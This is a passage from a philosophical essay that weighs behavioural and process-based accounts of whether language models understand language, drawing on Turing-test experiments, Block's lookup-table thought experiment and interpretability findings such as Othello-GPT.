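In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reach the much bolder conclusion that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add everyday connections between understanding, knowledge and action. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows something about it,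 and whatever knows things also believes them. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.

Most critics would reject the opening observation, so Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. Hardly anyone mistakes a pavement for a thinker or a neighbour for an object, and they would put the success rate well above 99%. A great many people have now used this ability on language models and judged that the models understand them, while knowing that the models have no bodies. Cappelen and Dever consider this strong evidence, which should prevail unless someone produces good evidence to the contrary.

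That success rate comes from a world in which only humans could hold a conversation. Until a few years ago, a detector that responded only to fluent conversation would have been just as accurate about anything that talked. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever consider the related worry that people detect other people rather than minds, and reply that readers readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But fictional creatures usually talk like people, so the reply doesn't show that people would notice if a fluent talker had no mind.

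Those who judge understanding by behaviour have a better answer to Searle. Suppose the police find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could be innocent, but that possibility doesn't make it less reasonable to suspect him. In the same way, Searle's Chinese room shows at most that something can give good answers without understanding. A sceptic has to identify what Searle lacks in the room, show that nothing could understand without it, and show that language models lack it too.

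People who favour judging by behaviour also argue that a model that predicts the next token may be doing more than that, just as a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen but is also worth a hundred dollars.

In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) add an argument from the history of science. The paper is about consciousness, not understanding, but much of its reasoning carries over. Many researchers look for consciousness in a machine by checking whether it performs the computations that a theory associates with consciousness in humans. Palminteri and Wu accept that a match could be sufficient, but deny that it is necessary. Psychologists inferred those computations from what people did in experiments, rather than observing them directly in the brain, after agreeing on which behaviour to count as a sign of consciousness. It would be odd to insist on the inferred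 process and ignore the kind of evidence that led to it.

Palminteri and Wu's alternative is the behavioural inference principle, under which we should attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They still think current language models are very likely not conscious, partly because the models lack bodies and can take on any number of personalities on command.

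### Definitions in terms of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and made predictability part of what it is to have a belief. In his essay "True Believers" (1981), he described three ways to predict a system such as a chess computer. Someone could trace the electricity through its circuits, study its program and assume it will run as written, or suppose that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, then work out which move would be sensible. Dennett called the third method, which is usually far easier, the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that there is no further fact about whether it really has them. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

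Dennett thought that describing people as having beliefs and desires picks out real patterns in the world and is not just a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth, including each motion of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order for shares. But unless they also thought of him as wanting to buy, they would miss the pattern that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

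On this view, the model that explained the pun about syntax understands the pun if assuming that it does keeps leading us to correct predictions about its behaviour. For example, we might predict what the model will say when someone replaces "syntax" with "spelling". The model's internal workings matter only insofar as they affect whether such predictions are correct.

Critics object that this makes belief too easy to attribute. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that an account like Dennett's may count chess computers as believers. Dennett was willing to say that even a thermostat has beliefs, in a very thin sense, because he thought it differed from a person only in degree. Someone who accepts this would treat a language model's understanding as a matter of degree too, and would credit the model with less whenever it does something that no one who understood the subject would do.

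Two computer scientists have made the idea precise enough to test. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, observe that nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. They therefore define a *scope* as a set of questions $Q$, together with a probability that each question will come up. A scoring rule $S$ gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1, and an answer that gets 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if

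$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))\big]\ \ge\ PG \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))=0\big)\ \le\ RID.$$

The condition on the left requires an average mark of at least a passing grade $PG$, such as 0.7. The condition on the right requires ridiculous answers to be very rare, for example fewer than one in a thousand. Ordinary mistakes are allowed. Answering "I don't know" may earn a high mark for an unsolved problem but very little for 1 + 1.

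Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer this as a definition of understanding, not just a test for it. They appeal to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing's practical effects is our whole idea of the thing. If all the behavioural evidence fits the claim that a system understands, they think we would learn nothing more of use by examining its internal state.

Since nobody can ask every question in a large scope, Leyton-Brown and Shoham work out how many randomly chosen ones are enough. The average mark is fairly easy to establish. If a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions, its true average is above 0.81 with 95% confidence. Ridiculous answers are harder to rule out because they are rare. If a system gives one with probability $r$, the chance that it gives none in $n$ questions is $(1-r)^n$. This falls below 5% only once $r$ exceeds roughly $3/n$, so a system that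 gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 questions could still have a rate of 3 in 1,000. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest about 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. An exam that long would be impractical for a school, and having people mark it at ten dollars an answer would cost $100,000.

This is why they value explanations. If a student multiplies two numbers correctly and states the method, the teacher learns how the student would do many other multiplications. Suppose half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half are about literature. Once a system gives a correct procedure for multiplying, the examiner can use all the remaining questions to test literature. Each of these is then as informative as two to four questions drawn from the whole scope.

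Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that an explanation can replace further questions only if we assume that the system really used the procedure it described and would use it reliably on every question the procedure covers. They accept only unambiguous procedures, such as program code or an equation, because models can produce convincing explanations that are worthless. Even so, the assumption that a system used its stated procedure is a claim about its internal process. A strict behaviourist could drop that assumption and keep the prediction about future answers, but would then have to check the prediction by asking more questions, which the explanation was meant to make unnecessary.

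In 2024 the two researchers concluded that language models did not yet understand any nontrivial domain, because their answers were too often ridiculous. An advantage of their definition is that anyone can repeat the test on newer models.

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four scholars at the University of California San Diego, including Leon Bergen and David Danks, arguing that current language models already have human-level general intelligence by reasonable standards. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports that they approached the question from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. General intelligence is a matter of how much a system can do, so a defender of the process-constraint view could accept their conclusion and still deny that the models understand anything. That would be much harder for someone who defines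 understanding by performance.

### Turing tests with language models

The parity argument is strongest if people cannot tell a model from a human being. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the most careful experiments on this question. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported five-minute conversations, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added an experiment with fifteen-minute conversations.

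In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages on a split screen with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then had to choose the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen about half the time. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 five-minute rounds. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

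Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Persona | Session | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
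| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human significantly more often than the real people it competed against, in both groups of participants. ELIZA's poor results show that the interrogators were not just guessing. The longer experiment, with 205 people and 396 games, nearly tripled the number of messages, but the interrogators still could not reliably pick out the modern models.

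These results support a claim about imitation more than one about understanding. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a persona, but instructions to be introverted and use slang are unlikely to have doubled its understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often mentioned style when explaining their choices. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. But he and Jones point out that tricks of style cannot fully explain the results, because a machine wins only by seeming more human than an actual person in the same game.

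Other experiments have given mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder because of the language and culture. Judges gave the right final verdict in 17 of 36 games, which is no better than chance. Speech was much harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners to English dialogues took various systems' spoken responses to be human between 0% and 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They recognised bots 60% of the time.

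These tests fall far short of Harnad's lifelong T2. A fifteen-minute conversation with a stranger doesn't test most of what a pen-pal does, such as remembering last year's letters or changing its mind over time. Jones and Bergen also limited each message to 300 characters. They propose tests lasting an hour or more, expert interrogators, and practice with feedback.

There is also evidence that the interrogators often missed detectable differences between the humans and the models. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick the human in 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute experiments. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89%. The detectors had an advantage, because the best of them were released after the models they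 were tested on and may have been trained on similar output. But T2 requires that nobody can tell the difference, and one that software can detect in a five-minute chat could become obvious to a friend over the years.

That difference may have nothing to do with understanding. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in the text, and it did badly at detecting ELIZA, which any attentive reader would recognise as a machine. Similarly, a foreign accent can reveal that a speaker is foreign without showing that she misunderstands anything. Defenders of the behavioural view need not require human style, and would do better to rely on a wide range of questions, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham do.

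### Learning from human text

Harnad's complaint that language models cheat by borrowing other people's words also applies to question-and-answer tests. When a person explains a pun well, it is usually because she has understood it. A model might show the same signs of understanding without having understood.

Palminteri and Wu's principle shows how much this matters. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. If $U$ stands for the claim that a model understands puns and $B$ for its good explanation of one, then

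$$P(U\mid B)=\frac{P(B\mid U)\,P(U)}{P(B)}.$$

An observer might initially think there is a 10% chance that the model understands puns, and that a model that did would explain this one well 90% of the time. If she believes a model without understanding would do so only 1% of the time, a good explanation raises her estimate to 91%. If she believes such a model would succeed half the time by imitation alone, her estimate rises only to 17%. She draws different conclusions from the same behaviour because of what she believes about training.

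Palminteri and Wu reply that researchers should choose tests that a model would probably fail if it were only imitating. The altered puns in *Pun Unintended* were a test of this kind, and the models failed many of them. If a model passed, the observer would have a much better reason to change her mind.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that training and understanding can both explain what a model does, just as nerve cells and reasons can both explain what a person does. They add that predicting the next token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a small task in logic, and that a model might learn to do it by learning some logic.

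Those who favour judging by behaviour also argue that explaining a model's answers by its training is uninformative. Next-token prediction accounts equally well for anything a model might write, so it doesn't help predict what the model will get right. By contrast, the claim that a model can work out what other people believe implies that it will succeed on a range of new problems, and failure on them would count against the claim.

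These replies work better for understanding than for consciousness. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training on descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model says it has experiences, since nobody needs to feel pain to write a plausible sentence about it. It is much harder to answer many new and difficult questions correctly without some method that suits the subject.

It is hard to know which questions are new to a model. Companies usually keep their training data secret, and a model may be able to copy the answer to a familiar question in which only the names have changed. Grzankowski and colleagues say that critics who blame copying should state how much novelty they require, and should remember that people also do better on familiar kinds of problems. This is fair, but defenders of the behavioural view must also state how much novelty they require, or they cannot say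 how far a good result should raise anyone's estimate of a model's understanding.

### Exams written for people

A further objection is that a short exam can test a person's understanding only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a rhyme scheme and apply it correctly to two or three poems almost certainly understands it, because a student who misunderstood it would have got one of these questions wrong. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that the same exam is valid for a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. A model that misunderstands things in other ways might answer every question correctly and still lack the concept. They call this a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

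In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then fills a gap in such a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly says that it doesn't. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the mistake would be very unlikely to choose that word.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The team then measured how often models failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly. The failure rate was 55% for deciding whether something was an example, 40% for producing an example under given constraints, and 40% for editing one. Random guessing would count as 100% on the scale used for the first task, so 55% corresponds to a wrong answer a little more than a quarter of the time. In a separate test, models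 often rejected examples they had produced themselves.

All seven models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 fail in this way. The argument about exams does not depend on the figures, because it would apply to any system whose mistakes differ from ours.

Defenders of the behavioural view can answer that such failures do not always mean the ability is missing. Grzankowski and colleagues use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. For example, models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". But a model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters, so its mistake may come from the form of its input rather than an inability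 to count.

People also have strange lapses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Nobody concludes that they don't understand the story. Cappelen and Dever argue more generally that minds differ in what they are good at, and that aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to deny that humans have minds because humans forget things.

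But if every inconvenient failure can be blamed on performance, no result will ever count against a model. The explanation for "strawberry" is convincing because researchers know how models receive text, which is a fact about their mechanism rather than their answers. Explaining away the rhyme that GPT-4o got wrong would require similar evidence about the mechanism, and the fact that people have lapses too is not such evidence.

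Another answer is that Mancoridis and colleagues discovered the problem by asking more questions. Their result shows that asking a model for a definition and a few examples is a poor test, and it casts doubt on accepting a model's explanations in place of many answers. It does not affect Leyton-Brown and Shoham's longer procedure. Their guarantee requires only that the examiner draw the questions at random from the scope, and it holds whether or not the system's errors resemble human ones.

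That guarantee covers only the scope from which the examiner drew the questions. If a model gives no ridiculous answers to 10,000 random questions about puns, the examiner can be confident about the next pun of the same sort, but not about a kind of joke nobody thought to include. With a human student, the examiner would fill this gap by assuming she had learned the subject as other people do. With a model, he has to widen the scope and test again, or find out how it arrived at its answers.

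## The case that the process must be of the right kind but need not be ours

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended psychologism, his name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems that would say exactly the same things in any conversation could still differ, with one intelligent and the other not. The process therefore matters even when knowing it wouldn't help anyone predict a model's answers. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else, so his question is close to whether a model understands anything.

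### A machine that only looks things up

Block begins by giving his opponents the best definition of conversational intelligence he can. Turing's test relies on judges, who may be gullible or prejudiced against anything that sounds like a machine, so Block leaves them out. Under his definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He refers to a capacity because an intelligent person who cannot move, or who pretends to be stupid, still has it. He also lets his opponents assume a definition of "sensible" that doesn't mention minds.

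He then describes a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing, so he imagines a large team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It repeats this procedure until the hour ends and does nothing else.

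Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that point in that conversation, and she deserves the credit. A machine that worked out the pun by general methods of learning and problem-solving would deserve the credit itself, even if people had built those methods into it.

Block's objection to Blockhead does not depend on programmers having written its replies. He says in a footnote that a machine of the same design that came together by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only match strings. His objection therefore differs from Harnad's complaint that language models cheat by using other people's words, which concerns where the words came from rather than what the machine does with them.

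A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. To support this, a critic has to find something the machine says, or would say, that shows it lacks intelligence. Block considers two candidates. The machine can't discuss events that happened after the programmers finished, but an intelligent castaway who had heard no news for twenty-five years couldn't discuss recent events either. The machine also runs out of conversation if the test lasts longer than planned, but people also stop conversing when they die.

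The critic could answer that people, unlike the machine, would be able to continue a conversation indefinitely if boredom, limited memory and death did not interfere. Block accepts this, but he points out that anyone who separates a speaker's real capacity from such interference has to describe the mechanisms behind human conversation, and is therefore no longer judging by behaviour alone.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

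The table would have to be absurdly large. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a model that chooses among $K$ tokens at each step can produce up to $K^L$ different sequences of $L$ tokens. With 50,000 possible tokens, a conversation of 500 tokens, which is about a page of text, has

$$50{,}000^{500}\approx 10^{2349}$$

possible forms. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if a single atom could store a whole conversation, the table would fill some $10^{2269}$ universes.

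Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, which the programmers would leave out, but the number left would still be enormous. Block discusses an estimate that counts only meaningful sentences and reaches $10^{1500}$ conversations for a one-hour test. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) calculates that even an extremely large machine that relied on memory alone could keep up a conversation for less than a minute.

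Block needs only a logically possible machine to refute a definition of intelligence, because a definition has to hold in every conceivable case. He adds that the obstacle to building the machine comes from physics. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head, and the laws of human psychology could stay the same. His argument therefore threatens Leyton-Brown and Shoham's position, since they define understanding by the quality of a system's answers. Blockhead would satisfy their definition for any set of questions its programmers had covered. They could accept that result, since they think a system's internal state adds nothing useful once the behavioural evidence is in, but many readers would take it as a reason to reject the definition.

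Blockhead is much less of a problem for people who treat behaviour only as evidence, because nobody needs to worry that a fluent stranger works that way. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) concludes that the human mind cannot be a lookup table, because people hold conversations that no such table could produce in practice. The same reasoning applies to language models. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's test, has 405 billion parameters, far too few to store a reply for every conversation it can have, so it must produce many of its replies in a way that needs less storage.

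If a system can hold a long conversation with limited memory, we can therefore infer something about its process. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests that critics of the lookup table should focus on the resources it needs. The table is finite and works, but those resources grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

A process that needs little storage can still be a poor one. Block imagines a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He thinks it might do as well as most people, who get bored in long tests and misread questions. Such a hybrid is a more realistic worry about language models than a complete lookup table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) examines the charge that these models are parrots, which on one reading means they have learned a lookup table from their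 training text. It cites tests of this claim that strongly suggest models do not always answer this way. They may still do so some of the time.

### Ruling out a process without requiring ours

Block anticipates the charge that psychologism is prejudice in favour of humans. He imagines that humans meet Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from theirs. Psychologists then discover that very different mechanisms produce the behaviour in each species. For example, one species might draw inferences directly from ordinary sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Translating takes extra work but makes the inferences simpler. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent.

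Psychologism implies only that at least one kind of process, such as Blockhead's, cannot make behaviour intelligent. It does not rule out any other process, including those no human has ever used. Block therefore defends the process-constraint view, though the constraint he states is very weak.

He disqualifies Blockhead because its processing lacks "richness". He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits that he wishes he could say more. He defends this vagueness by arguing that people could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if they had no better definition. That is a fair defence of a counterexample, but it is less helpful for judging a language model, which is a much less clear case than a paper clip.

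### Looking for the right process inside a model

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) recommends examining a model's actual mechanisms and asking whether they are the kind that intelligence requires. He is responding to a Microsoft team that credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of general intelligence after studying only its answers to prompts. His term "inner interpretability" covers research into a model's internal workings, including mechanistic interpretability.

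He has two worries about the team's method. The first is that researchers lack background knowledge about how language models work inside. Psychologists can draw conclusions from the behaviour of children and crows because evolutionary biology and brain research already show that both resemble adult humans internally. Mancoridis and colleagues make a similar point about exams. His other worry is mimicry. A horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, but further tests showed that he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been reading people's unintended cues. More tests would not expose Blockhead, though.

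Blockhead can only follow its script. Language models are more flexible, so Grzankowski turns to a story by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two English speakers, learns the statistical patterns in their signals and begins to answer in their place. The octopus learns and has no script, but Grzankowski says we still do not think it knows English, because nothing it does with a signal depends on what the signal means.

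It is puzzling how a meaning could affect a mechanism, and Grzankowski adopts the philosopher Fred Dretske's answer. Suppose some state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. At first the state may have no effect. But reaching up when it occurs brings food, so the animal learns to reach whenever it occurs. The state now controls the animal's arm because of what it indicates. Dretske holds that the state has thereby come to represent fruit, and that its representing fruit helps to explain why the animal reaches. A thermostat also contains a part that controls a boiler because it indicates temperature, but an engineer gave that part its role, whereas the animal's brain state acquired its role through learning. Grzankowski suggests that a language model's internal states could acquire such a role through training.

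He applies the idea to two discoveries. In one test, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had to complete a sentence in which John and Mary went shopping and John gave some milk to someone. The sentence stopped just before the recipient's name, and the model correctly supplied "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to a circuit that finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. Grzankowski considers this a dumb process because it works by counting names and takes no account of giving.

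The other discovery concerns Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they altered this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. If the record plays the role it seems to play, Grzankowski thinks this is a real spark of intelligence, though perhaps not enough to make the model an intelligent Othello player.

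He insists that the name-counting circuit's unfamiliarity is not his objection to it. Yet he contrasts it with a method that uses the facts that John is the giver and that people rarely give things to themselves, which sounds much like what a person would do. His verdict can be defended without appealing to how people think. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the shops. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a bottle of milk to", both names occur twice, so the circuit's procedure, as described, leaves no name to output. A method that tracked who was giving would still work, whether or not any human used it.

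### Three kinds of understanding, three mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz give a fuller account of what to look for. They define understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers by what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different ways one thing can appear. The mechanism is a feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature, for eyes, activates on the word in several languages, on the characters that represent eyes in faces made of punctuation, and on code that draws eyes.

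*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things through facts. For fixed facts, the mechanism lies mainly in the weights of the MLP. In a simplified case, a strong weight from the bridge feature to a feature for being in San Francisco makes activity in the first produce activity in the second. Facts that change require an internal record that the model updates as it reads. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT. A single move in Othello can flip many pieces, so the player who placed a piece on a square may no longer hold it. When researchers withheld from training every game with a certain opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, the model still made legal moves in those games. A later team found that it recorded the pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than as black and white.

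*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. Its mechanism is a circuit that computes the right output for a whole class of inputs. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, works for any content but does not count as principled understanding because it connects no facts. A better example is a tiny network trained on sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock. For a long time it answered the training sums correctly but failed on new ones. Then its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that a general circuit had formed alongside the memorised answers. The memorised answers later faded because the training method penalised large weights.

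Most of these results come from small networks trained on a single task. They show that training on prediction can produce such mechanisms, but give little idea of how often a large model uses them in ordinary conversation. Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" in which many mechanisms of very different quality work in parallel. When someone asks Claude 3.5 which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway responds to words like "plays" and makes sports in general more likely answers, while another responds to his name and makes basketball more likely. Other mechanisms reproduce training text, much as Blockhead reproduces entries from its table.

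Researchers have partly separated the two sorts. They estimated which of a model's weights mattered for many different inputs and which for only a few, then removed the second group. This suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts without a supplied text, but mostly spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text.

A model can also contain the right mechanism but fail to benefit from it. One circuit correctly processes the logical form of simple arguments, but other mechanisms respond to the content and can overwhelm this circuit. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if the premises are absurd. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb may be enough.

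Asking whether a model understands is therefore often too general, and it is better to ask which mechanisms produced a particular answer. Beckmann and Queloz grant that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts, whereas the mechanisms in language models seem to lack central control. They therefore think we should trust a model less than a person who answers equally well. They could be right about this even if some of the model's answers reflect real understanding.

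### The charge of anthropocentric bias

Some philosophers worry about the emphasis on what people do better. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of holding models to human standards without good reason.

The first mistake, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. One study asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English. They often did better when researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences, because answering a question about grammar is an extra task. In another study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. After seeing a few examples, models did as well as people or better.

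The second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the tendency to treat any substantial difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, however well the model performs. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use. They argue that this model is competent at addition, because competence depends on having a general and flexible method. A model that relied on an enormous table of memorised sums would not be competent, since it could not solve new ones.

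The charge of bias is a good criticism of anyone who infers from a model's unfamiliar method that it will fail on new problems. It has less force against the claim that understanding partly consists of a human-like process. Someone who holds that claim can agree that the model's method for addition is completely general and still deny that the model understands addition. Calling this denial a bias assumes that nothing justifies it, which is the point in dispute.

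Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the proper yardstick because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human text. They reply that the human case is a good place to start but does not supply necessary conditions. They also argue that if an ability were defined partly by physical make-up, silicon machines could never have it, and no experiment would be relevant. They conclude that researchers should compare algorithms.

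The second argument is weaker than the first, because a definition can legitimately exclude things before any experiment is done. Glass cannot be diamond, however brightly it sparkles, because diamond is carbon. A defender of the process-similarity view would need to show that understanding is like diamond in this respect. She could also avoid the argument by requiring only that a model use the same algorithm as humans, which experiments can investigate.

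### What makes a process the right kind

She must also say what makes a process "the right kind" if the human process is not the standard. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) shows how natural it is to turn to the human case for an answer. They distinguish human-level intelligence, thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, thinking in the way people do, and pursue the second. In their terms, a system mimics a capacity if it produces the usual signs without the mechanism that the capacity is ordinarily taken to require. Applying this test requires knowing which mechanism that is, and they draw their requirements, such as combining several senses in a body, largely from human cognition. However, they present their definition of true intelligence as a stipulation and do not claim to have shown that nothing else could be intelligent.

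Block also relies partly on the human case. In one footnote he suggests that the word "intelligence" refers to whatever natural kind human processing belongs to, as long as human processing is not as crude as Blockhead's. In another he calls an imaginary robot unintelligent because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours. If he is right, his Martians are intelligent only because their processing and ours have something important in common, though he does not say what.

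One candidate for the right kind of process is generalisation. If that only means performing well on new cases, it doesn't exclude Blockhead, which has a stored answer to everything anyone could type in an hour and so never meets a new case. Generalisation works better as a description of internal organisation. Blockhead stores each conversation separately, so deleting one would leave the others intact. In a system that worked out its puns, damage to one shared component would spoil many of them. Researchers can look for this difference by ablation, which means disabling parts of a system, without asking how people work out puns. But a pocket calculator also has shared components and can add numbers it has never added before, and few people would say that it understands addition.

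Compression is a related candidate. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure on which a table with $m$ entries of $b$ bits each scores

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{\log_2 m}{mb}.$$

If each entry is 100 bits, a table of about a thousand entries scores roughly 0.0001, and a table of a million scores about 0.0000002. The more a system relies on storage, the closer its score comes to zero. Dennett similarly proposed amending the behavioural definition to require that a system respond sensibly without exponential growth in the resources it needs.

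Block replies that this amendment concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on internal processing. He also thinks the amendment is ambiguous. If a system must avoid such an explosion altogether, human brains may fail, since they may only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is enough, a more efficient version of his machine might pass. Finally, he imagines a computer that predicts everything you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so its workload need not explode, but he believes it would not be thinking.

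He admits that this last argument is incomplete. He extends it to a computer that works from a correct theory of your psychology, and his doubts about that machine also raise a difficulty for the process-similarity view. If the theory is detailed enough, the computer works through a description of every step in your thinking, and defenders of the view must say whether working through a description counts as having the same process.

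Grzankowski's proposal suggests a third candidate, the causal use of representations. This criterion is too easy to satisfy by itself. The name-counting circuit in GPT-2 Small meets it, since the circuit has internal states that register repeated names, and training gave those states their role for that reason. Grzankowski allows that the model may even be intelligent about repeated words. But the right answer depends on who gave the milk to whom, and the circuit does not represent giving.

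The requirement is stricter if the representations must concern whatever makes an answer correct, because the standard then comes from the subject matter rather than from people. The joke about syntax works because the idea of being well formed applies to both code and jokes. A process that did not connect the two could tell which changes would ruin the joke only if it had stored the answers or used a shortcut that happened to work. This requirement excludes Blockhead and casts doubt on the name-counting circuit. A calculator also fails it if understanding addition includes knowing what sums are for, though someone who thinks understanding requires less could disagree.

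A defender of the process-similarity view can object that the idea of understanding as a grasp of connections came from philosophers who were thinking about people. That is true, but the examples we learn a concept from need not limit what it covers. People learned to tell the time from sundials, yet a quartz watch tells the time without a shadow. The defender may answer that understanding differs from telling the time because it is not defined by a function. She then needs a reason for that claim that does not assume the human process is essential.

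The human case helps to decide how much the right process must contribute to an answer. Someone who recites seven times eight from memory can still be credited with understanding multiplication, as long as she could work it out if she forgot. By the same standard, a model could understand a pun whose explanation it partly remembered, provided that a mechanism connecting the two senses could produce the explanation without the help of memory. Researchers would have to find that mechanism in the network and also show that it still determines the answer when a familiar phrase suggests the wrong one.

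## How alike two processes must be, and at what level of description

The process-similarity view requires a system's processes to match human ones at some stated level of description, and its implications depend almost entirely on which level its defenders choose. Any two processes are alike under some descriptions and different under others. For example, two people who work out 38 plus 47 are both adding, but their steps may differ. One might add the tens first, while the other starts with the units and carries a one.

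### Levels of description and kinds of equivalence

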